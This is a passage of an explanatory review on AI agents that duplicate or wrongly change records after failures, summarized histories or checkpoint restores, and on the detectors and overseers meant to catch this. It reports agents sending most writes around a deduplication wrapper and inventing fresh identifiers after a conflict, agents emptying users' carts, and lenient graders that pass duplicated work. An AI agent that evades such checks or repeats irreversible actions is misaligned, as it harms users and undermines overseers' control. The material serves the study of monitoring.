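Most of the harm from the older models was duplication, but most of the harm from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, was of other kinds. In three episodes the recovery emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began, and one of the model's wrong changes was an address record with message text in place of the street. The difference could come from the agent set-up rather than from newer models duplicating less, because gpt-oss-20b appears in only one set-up, which supplied 86 of the 100 newer episodes.

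The 24.6% figure mostly reflects purchases by older models. Only 9 of the 200 episodes used models from 2026, and 136 of the 145 confirmed episodes concern the shopping app. Harm also occurred in other apps. Of the 48 episodes where the first write could not be confirmed from the databases, 20 ended in harm, 15 of them after writes to the file, mail and payment apps. The failed block may not have caused the harm in every case, since an agent can order the wrong product even when no block fails.

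### Two detectors for repeats

Trofimov and Novikov tested two automatic signals that an overseer might use. The first, which they call Rule B, uses only the log of calls. It raises an alarm if the first block after the failure calls a function that the failed block had already called successfully, provided that the function creates or accumulates something. It ignores the arguments, so ordering paper after ordering toner would also set it off. The second, the multiplicity test, uses the databases. It raises an alarm if, at the end of the run, they contain more identical copies of something the failed block created, or a larger quantity in the cart.

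Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of harmful episodes that set off an alarm. Both cover 195 episodes, including those in which the first write was unconfirmed.

| Detector | Precision | Recall, duplications | Recall, all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Multiplicity test | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Rule B caught 21 of 28 duplications and gave about two false alarms. It missed the other seven because it examines only one block and only the functions that the failed block had completed. It caught none of the 23 other harmful episodes, which were destructions or wrong changes, because an agent can do such harm without repeating anything, for example by emptying a cart for the first time. Among the newer models, where only a quarter of the harm was duplication, its recall for all harm fell to 0.15.

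Agents reissued their writes after most failures, usually without harm. Rule B's precision stays high because somebody has already specified which functions it should ignore. These are functions that overwrite a value or are safe to repeat, and cart additions that empty the cart first. An alarm also counts as correct if the rest of the run contained any harm, even if the repeated call didn't cause it. The rule is still good enough for deciding which runs a person should inspect. The multiplicity test, as Trofimov and Novikov ran it, needs the final state of the databases, so the supplier may have shipped the second cartridge before the test can be run.

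### Matching calls by content

An overseer that wants to stop a duplicate has to decide about each call as it arrives. The obvious rule is to refuse a call if an earlier successful call used the same function with the same arguments. Trofimov and Novikov did not run such a program. They went through the 132 harmful writes in the 30 harmful recoveries and checked which would have matched an earlier call, under three definitions of "the same":

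- The strict form compares every argument except login details.
- The lenient form also ignores six flags that do not alter which object the call concerns, such as an instruction to clear the cart first.
- The third form keeps only the fields that identify the object, plus quantities and amounts.

| Writes | Total | Strict | Lenient | Identifying fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplications | 113 | 96 | 96 | 110 |
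| Destructions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong changes | 15 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| All harmful writes | 132 | 100 | 104 | 118 |
| Required writes also matched | – | 250 | 254 | 254 |

Even the strict form catches 85% of the duplicated writes. Most of those it misses come from one task, in which gpt-oss-20b repeatedly saved the same address under new names. The third form catches these because it ignores names and streets. It would therefore treat any two new addresses as the same, so a user who wanted to save both a home and an office address would get only one.

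Stopping only some of the harmful writes in a recovery may not be enough to rescue it. Matching would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 recoveries, depending on the form of matching used. Whichever form was used, 13 of these came from the three older models. For gpt-oss-20b, matching would have caught every harmful write in zero to four of 11 recoveries. These counts are upper limits, because an agent whose call is refused may change an argument and try again.

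The bottom row of the table shows the more serious problem. A scripted check of the cart showed that the task needed 250 to 254 of the matched writes. About 600 other matches were neither harmful nor needed. If a program had refused every match, only about one refusal in nine would have stopped a harmful write. The needed writes were spread over 30 episodes, 23 of which contained no harm, so refusing them would mostly have disrupted agents that were recovering properly.

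### The same product, added twice

All the required writes that matched were calls to two shopping-cart functions. Repeating a cart call can be a mistake or a necessity depending on what happened in between, so the call's content is not enough to tell which it is. Suppose the manager wants one toner cartridge. Here are two ways the agent might add it twice.

| Step | Agent reruns the block | Agent starts over |
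|---|---|---|
| Adds one cartridge | 1 in cart | 1 in cart |
| First attempt to order fails | 1 in cart | 1 in cart |
| Empties the cart | Does not do this | 0 in cart |
| Adds one cartridge again | 2 in cart | 1 in cart |
| Places the order | Buys 2 | Buys 1 |
| Result if a program blocks the second addition | Buys 1 | Buys nothing |

In both columns, the two additions are identical, including all their arguments. Blocking the second addition corrects the error in the first history but creates one in the second history. Exempting the cart from the rule would avoid the false matches, but an extra cartridge could then enter the order unchecked.

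A program that could check the cart's contents against the one cartridge the manager wanted would classify both histories correctly. Trofimov and Novikov recommend this kind of monitoring, which compares the state of the outside system with the task instead of searching for repeated calls. It requires more of the overseer, which must be able to read the cart and find out what quantity is wanted.

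Emptying the cart is not a safe habit for agents either. It prevents the surplus cartridge but also removes any envelopes the manager had already put in the cart. In three of the study's four destructive writes, the agent repeated an earlier addition with the flag that clears the cart first, so the call counted as new under the strict form but as a repeat under the lenient one.

### Why Amazon asks the customer

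Amazon's engineers had considered matching requests by content long before agents wrote code. In the article copied on Hypothesis, Featonby notes that this appears simpler for both sides because customers don't have to supply anything. Amazon still prefers an identifier from the customer, because a customer may want two identical servers, and matching by content could mistake the second request for an unwanted repeat.

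Content matching treats requests that look alike as the same request, whereas an identifier lets the customer mark which requests are the same. AWS told customers of its server-rental service to use a new identifier for each new server. If a request reuses an identifier with different parameters, the service returns an error and doesn't try to determine which version the customer meant. Featonby explains that it is safest to assume the customer intended a different outcome. The service's logs also include the identifiers, so an auditor can see afterwards whether a customer presented two requests as one operation or two.

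Amazon still offers content matching as an option. According to AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*, customers of its message-queue service can have it compute an identifier from the body of each message and discard any match within five minutes. AWS's *When to provide a message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS* lists cases in which the sender should supply the identifier instead. In one, identical messages must count separately, so content matching would lose a wanted message. In another, differing messages must count as one, for example because each contains a retry counter, so content matching would let a duplicate through.

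Comparing only selected fields prevents some mistakes but allows others. An AWS programming toolkit suggests computing the key for a purchase from the customer and the product. If the key covered the whole request, a trivial change in a technical header would make a retry look like a new purchase, and the customer would pay twice. But with the narrower key, a customer who deliberately buys the same product again while the key is still valid appears to be retrying.

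*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes the same approach for tools built for agents. Every tool that writes data would compute a key from selected inputs. If a later call produced the same key within 24 hours, the default window, the tool would return the stored result of the first call. As with the content-based keys in Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, the tool could discard a second order that the user wanted. The agent would get the first order's confirmation and have no reason to suspect a problem. A payment gateway that rejects a suspected duplicate with an error at least gives the shopper a chance to object.

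Customer-supplied identifiers can also miss unwanted repeats when software generates the identifiers. Amazon's command-line tool, as Featonby describes, creates an identifier if the caller gives none and reuses it for its own automatic retries, so a retry after a lost reply is recognized as a repeat. But if an agent rewrites its code and runs the command again, the new command gets a new identifier and is treated as a separate request.

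### Identifiers chosen by the model

The model may be able to identify the operation when neither the content of a call nor the software beneath it can. Trofimov and Novikov tested this in a small pilot, replaying 17 episodes up to the failed block and letting gpt-oss-20b continue from there. Ten of the original recoveries had done harm, and seven contained legitimate repetition. The model had to choose an operation identifier for each write and send both through a wrapper, which treated the identifier as an idempotency key and reported a conflict if the model reused it with different arguments.

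Six of the 17 continuations did harm without the wrapper, and five did with it. The model sent 503 of 823 write requests around the wrapper, so the researchers also tried rejecting every direct write. The model then used the wrapper for every write, and seven continuations did harm. In the two that had not done harm before, each write went through the wrapper but either carried a new identifier or was a wrong change with nothing earlier to match.

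The difficulty is clearest in a further test on the ten harmful episodes, in which the researchers themselves assigned identifiers to the failed block's calls. Three times the model tried to repeat finished work under an assigned identifier with altered arguments, and the wrapper reported a conflict. Each time the model invented a new identifier and went ahead.

The pilot cannot show whether the wrapper raises or lowers the rate of harm, because differences of one or two episodes in 17 could easily be noise, and it used hand-picked cases, one small model and one prompt. The finding that agents invent identifiers is better supported. Trofimov and Novikov cite Rubicon, a study of agents recovering from crashes, in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

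*RetryBench* tested a much easier task than the pilot, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Its prompt told the model which operation it was retrying and which key belonged to it, so the model only had to copy the key. When the prompt displayed only the original key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in 40 of 40 decisions, and in 117 of 120 in a second round. When Luna retried wrongly, it always used the decoy key on display and never made one up. In the pilot, the model had to recognise that a line in its new code was the same operation as a line in its old code, and then remember what it had called that operation. Stronger models may manage this too, but the pilot did not include any.

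Trofimov and Novikov conclude that protection against duplicates should not depend only on identifiers from the model. One older remedy, which does not require recognising repeats, is for the software to hold back a block's writes until the whole block has succeeded, so that a failed block leaves no writes for a retry to duplicate. Trofimov and Novikov's data do not cover this remedy, and it cannot work everywhere. In an earlier paper, they give the example of an agent negotiating for its user, which must send an offer before it can learn how the other side will respond.

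### Graders that accept duplicates

Trofimov and Novikov had to create new labels for harm partly because a benchmark's own pass-or-fail result can miss it. Lia and Dipta's agent paid Alex twice, yet the run passed all its automatic checks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* explains how a grader can overlook a duplicate. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Richard Abrich, who carried out the paper's audit, repeated the last request, creating a fourth, and the tests still passed.

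The tests store each new request in a lookup table under the recipient's name, then compare the table with the expected shares. Two requests to the same person occupy one entry, so the comparison misses the duplicate. In a task about queueing songs, the tests compare sets, which do not record how often an item occurs. The duplicate passed in all three variants of both tasks. Tests for three other kinds of task did reject a repeated write that changed the data.

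AppWorld's tests were much better at detecting missing or wrong work, and rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had planted such an error. He designed the errors after reading the tests' code, so the contrast partly reflects which errors he chose. Adding one check on the number of new records in each task was enough to reject all six duplicates. The check still accepted the six correct runs and all 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed.

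A lenient grader can also affect how models behave, because developers use the same tests to reward models in training. Three published training methods include the dinner task and compute rewards from test results alone, so all three would give the run with the extra request the same reward as the correct run. This would not encourage duplicate requests, but it would not correct a model that already made them. The practical effect may be slight, since Abrich trained no models and the dinner task makes up only 3 of the 90 training tasks.

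Agents also make this mistake when no one has planted it. Of 249 AppWorld baseline runs from 2024 that created a payment request, 29 sent the same request twice, and six of those left two identical new requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, but only nine failed a check that there was exactly one request. The other 20 failed for unrelated reasons, so a more capable agent that made the same repeat but got everything else right might have passed.

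Replacing the tests with a language model that reads the run does not yet solve the problem. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a benchmark for such judges, on which the best judge for runs with bad side effects identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs. Anyone who tunes a repeat detector against graders like these will also misjudge the detector, because a second payment request that it correctly flags in a run the tests have passed will be counted as a false alarm.

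## Agents that have lost the record of what they did: loops and restarts

Some agents repeat an action because they have no record of having done it, unlike an agent that reruns a program after seeing its error message. A language model's only memory of a task is its context, the text it receives before it chooses each step. If the 10:02 toner order is missing from that text, the agent at 10:04 is in much the same position as one that has never ordered toner. Software may have removed the order while shortening a long history, or a framework may have returned the agent to a state saved at 10:01. The overseer's log still contains the order, so the overseer can know about it even though the agent does not.

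### What counts as a loop

Chen and colleagues define a loop as a call that repeats an earlier call in the same run, with the same arguments, and returns the same observation. They ignore differences in spacing and argument order, but the observations must match exactly. They count a run as looping if it contains at least one such call.

The observation is part of the definition because the world can change between two identical calls. Suppose the office agent starts a stock report that takes ten minutes, and checks its status every minute. The replies "20% done", "60% done" and "finished" each contain something new, so none of these calls is a loop. If the service returned only "running" until the report was ready, the definition would count every check after the first that returned "running" as a loop, even though the agent would be behaving just as sensibly.

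A repeat that produces a new observation is not necessarily worthwhile either. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, could see its full history, such repeats made up 8.9% of its actions and exact loops 6.6%. The odds of failure were twice as high for tasks with repeats that produced a new observation as for tasks without them, and 1.6 times as high for tasks with exact loops as for tasks without them. Chen and colleagues chose exact loops because these increased the most when software shortened the history, to 24.8% of actions, while broader kinds of repetition changed much less.

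An overseer can apply this definition only after a call has run, because until then there is no observation to compare. That delay is harmless for a status check, but if the agent repeats a toner order, the second cartridge is already on its way.

### Deleting the record of one action

Chen and colleagues tested whether a missing record causes repeats. They used CodeGym, a collection of coding puzzles that an agent solves by calling functions, and took 300 histories from 253 tasks. Each history had already been through summarization and stopped just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. The researchers made two versions of each history, one with the most recent completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model made the same call again in 48.8% of samples without the record, compared with 3.3% with it. The researchers had fixed the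 300 stopping points before running the model on them, so they could not have picked the ones where the deletion would matter most.

This is close to the counterfactual test of whether an agent would act again if it knew how its first action had turned out. The added text is also less likely to work as a hint, because it is only the agent's own record.

A second experiment tested which part of the record reduces repeated calls. At 150 points where the model had looped, it repeated the call 43.3% of the time with no record and 15.3% with the original record. When the context gave only the value the call had returned, without saying that the agent had made the call, the rate was 18.9%. The returned value alone therefore accounted for most of the reduction (24.4 of 28 percentage points). An agent that has lost the record of its toner order may need to be told only that a cartridge is on its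 way to avoid ordering another.

The third experiment compared pointless repeats with reasonable ones. It added 80 points at which the same call had earlier returned something different, so checking again made sense. The table shows how often the model made the call.

| What the context contained | Points where the agent had looped | Points where checking again made sense |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
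| History with the record deleted | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| History with the record present | 16.5% | 51.7% |

Restoring the record cut the pointless repeats by more than two thirds and the reasonable ones by about a fifth. The counterfactual test predicts the same pattern for the toner orders. An agent that had forgotten its first order would stop when it saw the confirmation, while one that meant to buy two would still place the second order.

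But many agents repeat calls that they can still see. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs in which it had its full history. With summarized histories, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context in 25.2% of runs. The record also seems to influence the agent less as it takes more steps. In the cases where it had looped, the model repeated the call 4.9% of the time when it had only just made it, but 16.5% of the time at the point where it had originally looped. So a confirmation from 10:02 may have little effect on an agent that has taken thirty other steps since.

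### What happens when software summarizes the history

Most long-running agents eventually lose part of their record. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), when the context is nearly full, widely used coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor mostly ask a model to summarize the work so far, then discard the original text and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. In the paper's test of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Compaction could therefore remove the manager's instruction to buy only one cartridge as well as the record of buying it.

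In the CodeGym experiments, the software kept the task and the six latest messages and replaced everything in between with a summary. The table gives the share of runs that looped, with and without summarizing. Only longer tasks triggered a summary, and runs on longer tasks loop more anyway, so the Gemini figures compare the same tasks in both conditions. The last two columns show how often summarized runs failed, based on partly different sets of tasks.

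| Model | Loops, full history | Loops, summarized | Failures, runs with a loop | Failures, runs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
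| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Summaries increased looping in every model except Llama, which looped often with or without them. The summaries came unusually early, at about 4,100 tokens (word fragments) of history for the open models and 1,400 for Gemini. A deployed agent can usually hold far more history, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an office agent would loop in a day.

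Keeping better records did not solve the problem. The standard instruction already asked the summarizing model to keep executed actions and their results. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit ledger of past actions to the summaries, Qwen3-8B looped in 62.7% of runs, slightly more than before. Even with the best method for choosing what to keep from a long history, it looped more often than it did with the full history in view.

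Runs with loops failed more often in all the models measured, but the loops may not have caused the failures. Harder tasks take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to loop, and an agent may start repeating itself because it is already lost.

### Blocking repeats and training against them

One remedy is a program that refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of runs that executed a loop from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the agent still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and it solved 25.3% of tasks instead of 25.1%. For this model, loops therefore seem to be more a symptom of failure than its cause.

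A blocker has to decide before the call runs, so it cannot tell whether the call would return something new. An agent checking on its stock report would get "20% done" every time, even after the report had finished. When it is applied to writes, the blocker is a form of content matching, and it would block an order for a second cartridge that the manager wanted.

Chen and colleagues' own remedy, DeLoop, retrains the model. It searches the agent's past runs for loops and pairs each looping call with the first later call that was different and not itself a loop. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the later call over the looping one in the same situation. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the runs contain both calls in every pair. After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs and proposed repeats in 13.6% of tasks. Its success rate barely changed,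 but similar training raised success from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B.

Some of the improvement comes from taking fewer actions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any agent unable to tell new actions from repeats. If each action has at least a probability δ of being a loop, given what the agent can see, then an agent that takes W such actions makes at least δW loops on average. To keep the average below ε loops per task, it can take at most ε/δ such actions. If δ is 0.2 and the target is half a loop per task, the limit is 2.5 actions. DeLoop cut the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five, and at points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one was much more likely to declare the task finished. But the trained model also looped less at every stage of a run, so stopping early does not explain all of the improvement.

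The training has a drawback for an agent that sometimes needs to repeat itself. When checking again made sense, the trained model did so 36.1% of the time, down from 51.7%.

### Detectors for running agents

Anyone designing a program to detect loops in an agent's actions has to choose what the program compares. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, first reduced each step of a bug-fixing agent to the name of the tool it used and searched for repeated sequences. They found few loops this way and concluded that tool names are not enough to separate reasonable iteration from unproductive loops. A programmer who alternates between editing and testing produces the same sequence of names whether or not they are getting closer to fixing the bug.

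Their later system also considers each step's purpose, its arguments and what it returned. Across 1,080 bug-fixing runs, it raised 48 alarms for cycles of steps with the same purpose and 1,841 for stretches of work that resembled each other. A language model reviewing the context upheld about 60% of each kind. The system also raised 164 alarms for three identical calls in a row, and usually reminded the agent of what it was doing. The agent stopped repeating the call after 80 of these alarms, but in 60 of those cases it started repeating calls again later in the task. Reminders made little difference to the number of bugs fixed. Agents fixed 101 of 270 bugs without reminders and between 99 and 105 with them, depending on the form of the reminder.

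Yang and colleagues waited for a third identical call because agents in their pilot study had often moved on by themselves after two. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) also starts counting at the third occurrence. It treats repetition as a sign that an agent may need help, not as proof of failure, because its agents also repeated themselves in successful runs.

Deployed detectors allow even more repetition before they flag an agent. *Agent Stuck Detector*, from the documentation for the widely used coding agent OpenHands, describes a program that flags an agent when the same action produces the same observation four times or an error three times. The program considers only what has happened since the user's last message, and ignores details such as timestamps and event numbers. OpenClaw's *Loop detection* describes a framework that warns about repeated calls with the same arguments, but blocks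 them only if the outcomes are identical too. It has a separate detector for status checks, and a guard that starts after compaction, when an agent has filled its context and summarized it, to stop the agent from falling into the same loop again.

These thresholds suit the detectors' purpose of saving time and computing costs, but they would do little to prevent duplicate toner orders. By the fourth identical order, the manager would own three surplus cartridges. If each order returned a new order number, the rule for identical observations would never apply.

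### Agents restored from a saved state

A restart can remove a record more completely than a summary does. Many frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can resume from after a crash or to try a different approach. If the office agent goes back to a checkpoint from 10:01, its 10:02 order is gone from its history, but the supplier still has it.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank and a coding agent, Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B. After the agent made a payment, the researchers restored it to a checkpoint from just before that payment. The agent paid again in all ten trials, whereas it never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. The bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number each time, so the second payment looked like a separate one.

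Ordinary programs usually avoid this because they send the same request again when they restart. A language model writes its request again from scratch, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording even at settings meant to remove randomness. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of problems with tool side effects, including duplicate emails and charges, in all 12 agent frameworks they examined. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reports come mostly from users' complaints, so they are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

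The duplicate may not appear in the framework's own records. In one of Khan's tests, CrewAI restarted a task by rebuilding its state from the beginning. The final total in that state was 11, the correct answer, but a separate ledger showed that the first step's effect had happened twice. Another framework, LangGraph, does not rerun steps that succeeded, according to its documentation. Khan killed its process at each of the four points where a two-step task had saved only part of its progress, and each time LangGraph repeated finished work when it restarted. An overseer therefore needs a record kept outside the framework, such as the supplier's list of orders.

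A crash or a restore may also be deliberate. Someone who would gain from a second payment has a reason to cause the failure that leads to it, and an insider who can restore an agent to an earlier state might use an old approval for something it never covered. In both cases the agent's own behaviour may look innocent, because it has lost the record. In a small test of reused approvals, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reused one.

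### Replaying an action or declaring a new one

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, in which a program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring fields that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and focusing on those that show intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call amounted to the same action as a logged one, the program would return the logged reply without acting again. If the calls differed, it would block the new one until the agent explicitly declared a new branch, meaning a separate line of work with its own effects.

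This would have stopped the double payments if the comparison had worked, but Zheng and colleagues tested only the problem, not the remedy. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls or be fooled. Toner orders, for example, could be hard to sort. The agent might order a cartridge with the note "for the third floor", crash, and after the restore order one with the note "for the copy room". The second note could be a new wording for the same cartridge or the only sign that the manager wanted another. If the manager wanted two cartridges and neither order had a note, the orders would look identical. The program would then need to match each log entry only once, or it would treat the second order as a repeat and the second cartridge would never arrive.

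Khan proves that in one common situation a program cannot reliably tell a deliberate repeat from an accidental one without a declaration. Suppose the agent pauses for approval, the manager approves, and the supplier receives the order. A second, identical approval for the same pause then arrives. The network may have delivered the manager's click twice, in which case nothing should happen, or the manager may have gone back to that point to buy another cartridge, in which case another order should go out. If nothing in the message distinguishes the two cases, the receiving program has the same information in both, so it must behave the same way and will be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because the probability of correctly doing nothing in the first case and the probability of correctly ordering in the second add up to at most one, so the program errs at least half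 the time in at least one of the cases.

The message can supply the missing fact with a flag for a new branch, a count of the manager's answers, or an identifier for each request. Without such a marker, a framework has no reliable way to tell a deliberate repeat from an accidental one, and it can err in either direction. In live tests with two Claude models, when a second answer to the same approval request differed from the first, LangGraph used the first answer in all 80 runs.

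A marker also has to survive the restore. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has a school's approval to buy one laptop. The agent authorizes payment to one supplier, then goes back to a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier. Its next request may belong to the purchase already approved or to a new one. The paper proves that a system with complete lists of calls, actions and approvals can still be unable to tell which, if it has lost the links between them. The tool's name and the text of the call cannot restore those links. The paper's solution is to tie each call to its purchase in a record that the agent cannot alter. The software can then recognise a repeated approval request as part of the first purchase and reuse the earlier approval. Somebody must still define the purchases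 before the agent starts.

### What the agent could see when it repeated itself

Chen and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much it helps an overseer to know whether an agent could see its earlier action. Suppose the overseer initially thinks a second call is equally likely to be useful or pointless, and then sees the agent make it. If the record of the first call was in the context, the chance that the repeat is useful rises to 51.7 / (51.7 + 16.5), or 76%. If the record was missing, the chance is 64.8 / (64.8 + 53.3), or 55%, barely above the initial 50%. For the model trained with DeLoop, the same calculation gives 81% with the record and 72% without it.

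These numbers come from one small model solving puzzles, and "useful" there means that checking again made sense, not that a user wanted two of something. The general pattern probably still applies to the toner order. If the agent could not see its first order, the second is very weak evidence that the manager wanted two cartridges, however carefully the agent reasoned before placing it. To find out whether the agent could see the first order, the overseer needs the text the model received at 10:04, because the full log will contain that order either way.

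If the 10:02 confirmation was missing from the agent's context, the overseer can hold the second order, add the confirmation back and let the agent choose again. After a restore, the confirmation has to come from the supplier or from a log outside the agent's saved state. If the agent drops the order, the repeat was probably accidental. If it orders again, or if the confirmation was in its context all along, the repeat is more likely to be deliberate. The overseer should still check how many cartridges the manager asked for, because agents can also loop even when the confirmation is in their context.

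## How people infer intentions from mistaken actions

An overseer that sees only an agent's actions has to infer what the agent was trying to do. People do this with one another all the time, and cognitive scientists have built models that reproduce many of their judgements. Most of these models use inverse planning. The observer assumes how agents choose actions to reach their goals, then infers which goal best explains the actions it has seen.

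### From actions back to goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, write in this form:

P(M | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | M, environment) × P(M | environment)

M stands for a mental state, such as a goal or a belief. The probability of a goal after seeing the actions is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. For the toner orders, the candidate goals are getting one cartridge and getting two.

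The answer depends heavily on how the observer thinks agents choose. Suppose the observer assumes that agents always take the best action for their goal and know how their earlier actions turned out. An agent that wanted one cartridge would then never place a second order, so the 10:04 order has zero probability under that goal. The observer would therefore be certain that the goal was two cartridges, even if only one manager in a thousand ever wants two.

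Many models relax the assumption that agents always choose the best action by adding Boltzmann noise, which makes better actions more likely but still allows worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αV), where V is the action's value to the agent and α is how reliably the agent picks the better option. Suppose stopping is worth 0.4 more than ordering again to an agent that wants one cartridge, and 0.4 less to an agent that wants two. A second order then multiplies the odds that the agent wants two by exp(0.4α). If those odds start at 1 to 99, the chance that the agent wants two rises to 7% when α is 5 and to 97% when α is 20. An observer that believes agents are nearly perfect will therefore interpret almost every repeat as intended.

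Many accidental repeats are not random slips, so assuming more noise in the agent's actions is a poor way to explain them. An agent that orders again after a timeout may be doing the best it can with what it knows. To recognise the second order as a retry, the observer has to model the agent's beliefs and plans as well as its goal.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent that can make mistakes at three levels. It can briefly pursue a garbled version of its goal, like someone who means to spell "pear" but has "paer" in mind. It can plan only a few steps ahead and so use up something it will need later. It can also slip and take a random action instead of the one it planned. The observer's model infers the original goal while allowing for all three kinds of mistake.

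The researchers compared the model with people using animations of an agent in a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. Twenty people watched 16 animations, which paused at chosen points so that viewers could pick the gem or gems they thought the agent was most likely after. In one animation, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. Viewers settled on the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the agent would never reach it. A Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem instead, because that was now the only one the agent could reach without a key.

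In the other experiment, 32 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the agent stacked "paer", they recognised a misspelling of "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

After excluding two people from the first experiment and five from the second, the researchers found that the full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Overall, the full model matched people's judgements better than the Boltzmann model and versions with one kind of mistake removed. In the maze, however, models that allowed only for slips fitted the animations of slips slightly better, though they did much worse on mistaken plans. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues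 attribute this to the agent correcting itself after one or two moves, which makes a bad plan look much like a slip.

A model that leaves out one kind of mistake tends to overestimate another. With the blocks, the full model fitted best when it assumed that 5% of actions were slips. When the researchers removed mistaken goals from the model, the best-fitting rate rose to 20%, the highest they tried. An overseer that knew about loops but not about timeouts might similarly conclude that agents loop far more often than they do.

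People could also infer the goal without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. When asked about the last two animations they had seen, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, and they never reported a mistake where there was none. But they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time.

An overseer has a harder job than these viewers, who had a short list of possible goals and often saw the animated agent reveal the right one by correcting itself. After the 10:04 order, the ordering agent may do nothing more that indicates how many cartridges the manager wanted. The correlations also measure agreement with people rather than accuracy, and the researchers designed the animations to contain recognisable mistakes.

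### Agents that plan a few steps ahead

The planning part of the model comes from Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent searches for a plan until it runs out of a randomly chosen budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. It also replans when something unexpected happens. In simplified form, the observer computes

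P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(observations | plan) × P(plan | goal)

where the sum covers all the plans that an agent with that goal might have made, including bad ones. There are too many to list, so a program keeps a sample of possible goals and plans, and gives more weight to those that match each new observation. In the toner example, "order, and order again if no reply comes" is one possible plan for getting a single cartridge. Once the observer includes it, the second order no longer rules out that goal.

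In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten maze animations, six of which showed a poor or failed plan. The program's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model, even though that model was given the agents' full paths in advance. In one animation, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People and the program inferred that its goal was the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it assumes a kind of noise that makes an agent quite likely to undo what it has just done.

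The program also has to infer the goals of agents that do not plan as it assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues checked its best guess three quarters of the way through each run. With the blocks, it was right 87% of the time for agents that matched its assumptions, 73% for real people, and 43% for agents that used a cruder way of judging how close they were to the goal. Part of the drop to 43% came from the cruder agents' erratic behavior, which would make their goals hard to infer under any model. In the maze, the program did slightly better on people (79%) than on the matched agents (73%).

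Richer models of the agent take longer to run and are not always more accurate. Pöppel and Kopp had people with different amounts of information steer through mazes, and found that a model covering all the possible mental states at once quickly required too much computation. Switching between simpler models, each for one kind of uncertainty, required less computation and predicted people's moves better. An overseer could similarly assume that the agent knows its first order went through, unless the log contains a timeout or a restart.

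### What infants use

People start to distinguish deliberate actions from accidental ones before they can say much. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult performed two actions on a toy, after which something interesting happened. The adult marked some actions as deliberate by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!". The 20 infants then copied almost twice as many of the "There!" actions as the "Woops!" actions.

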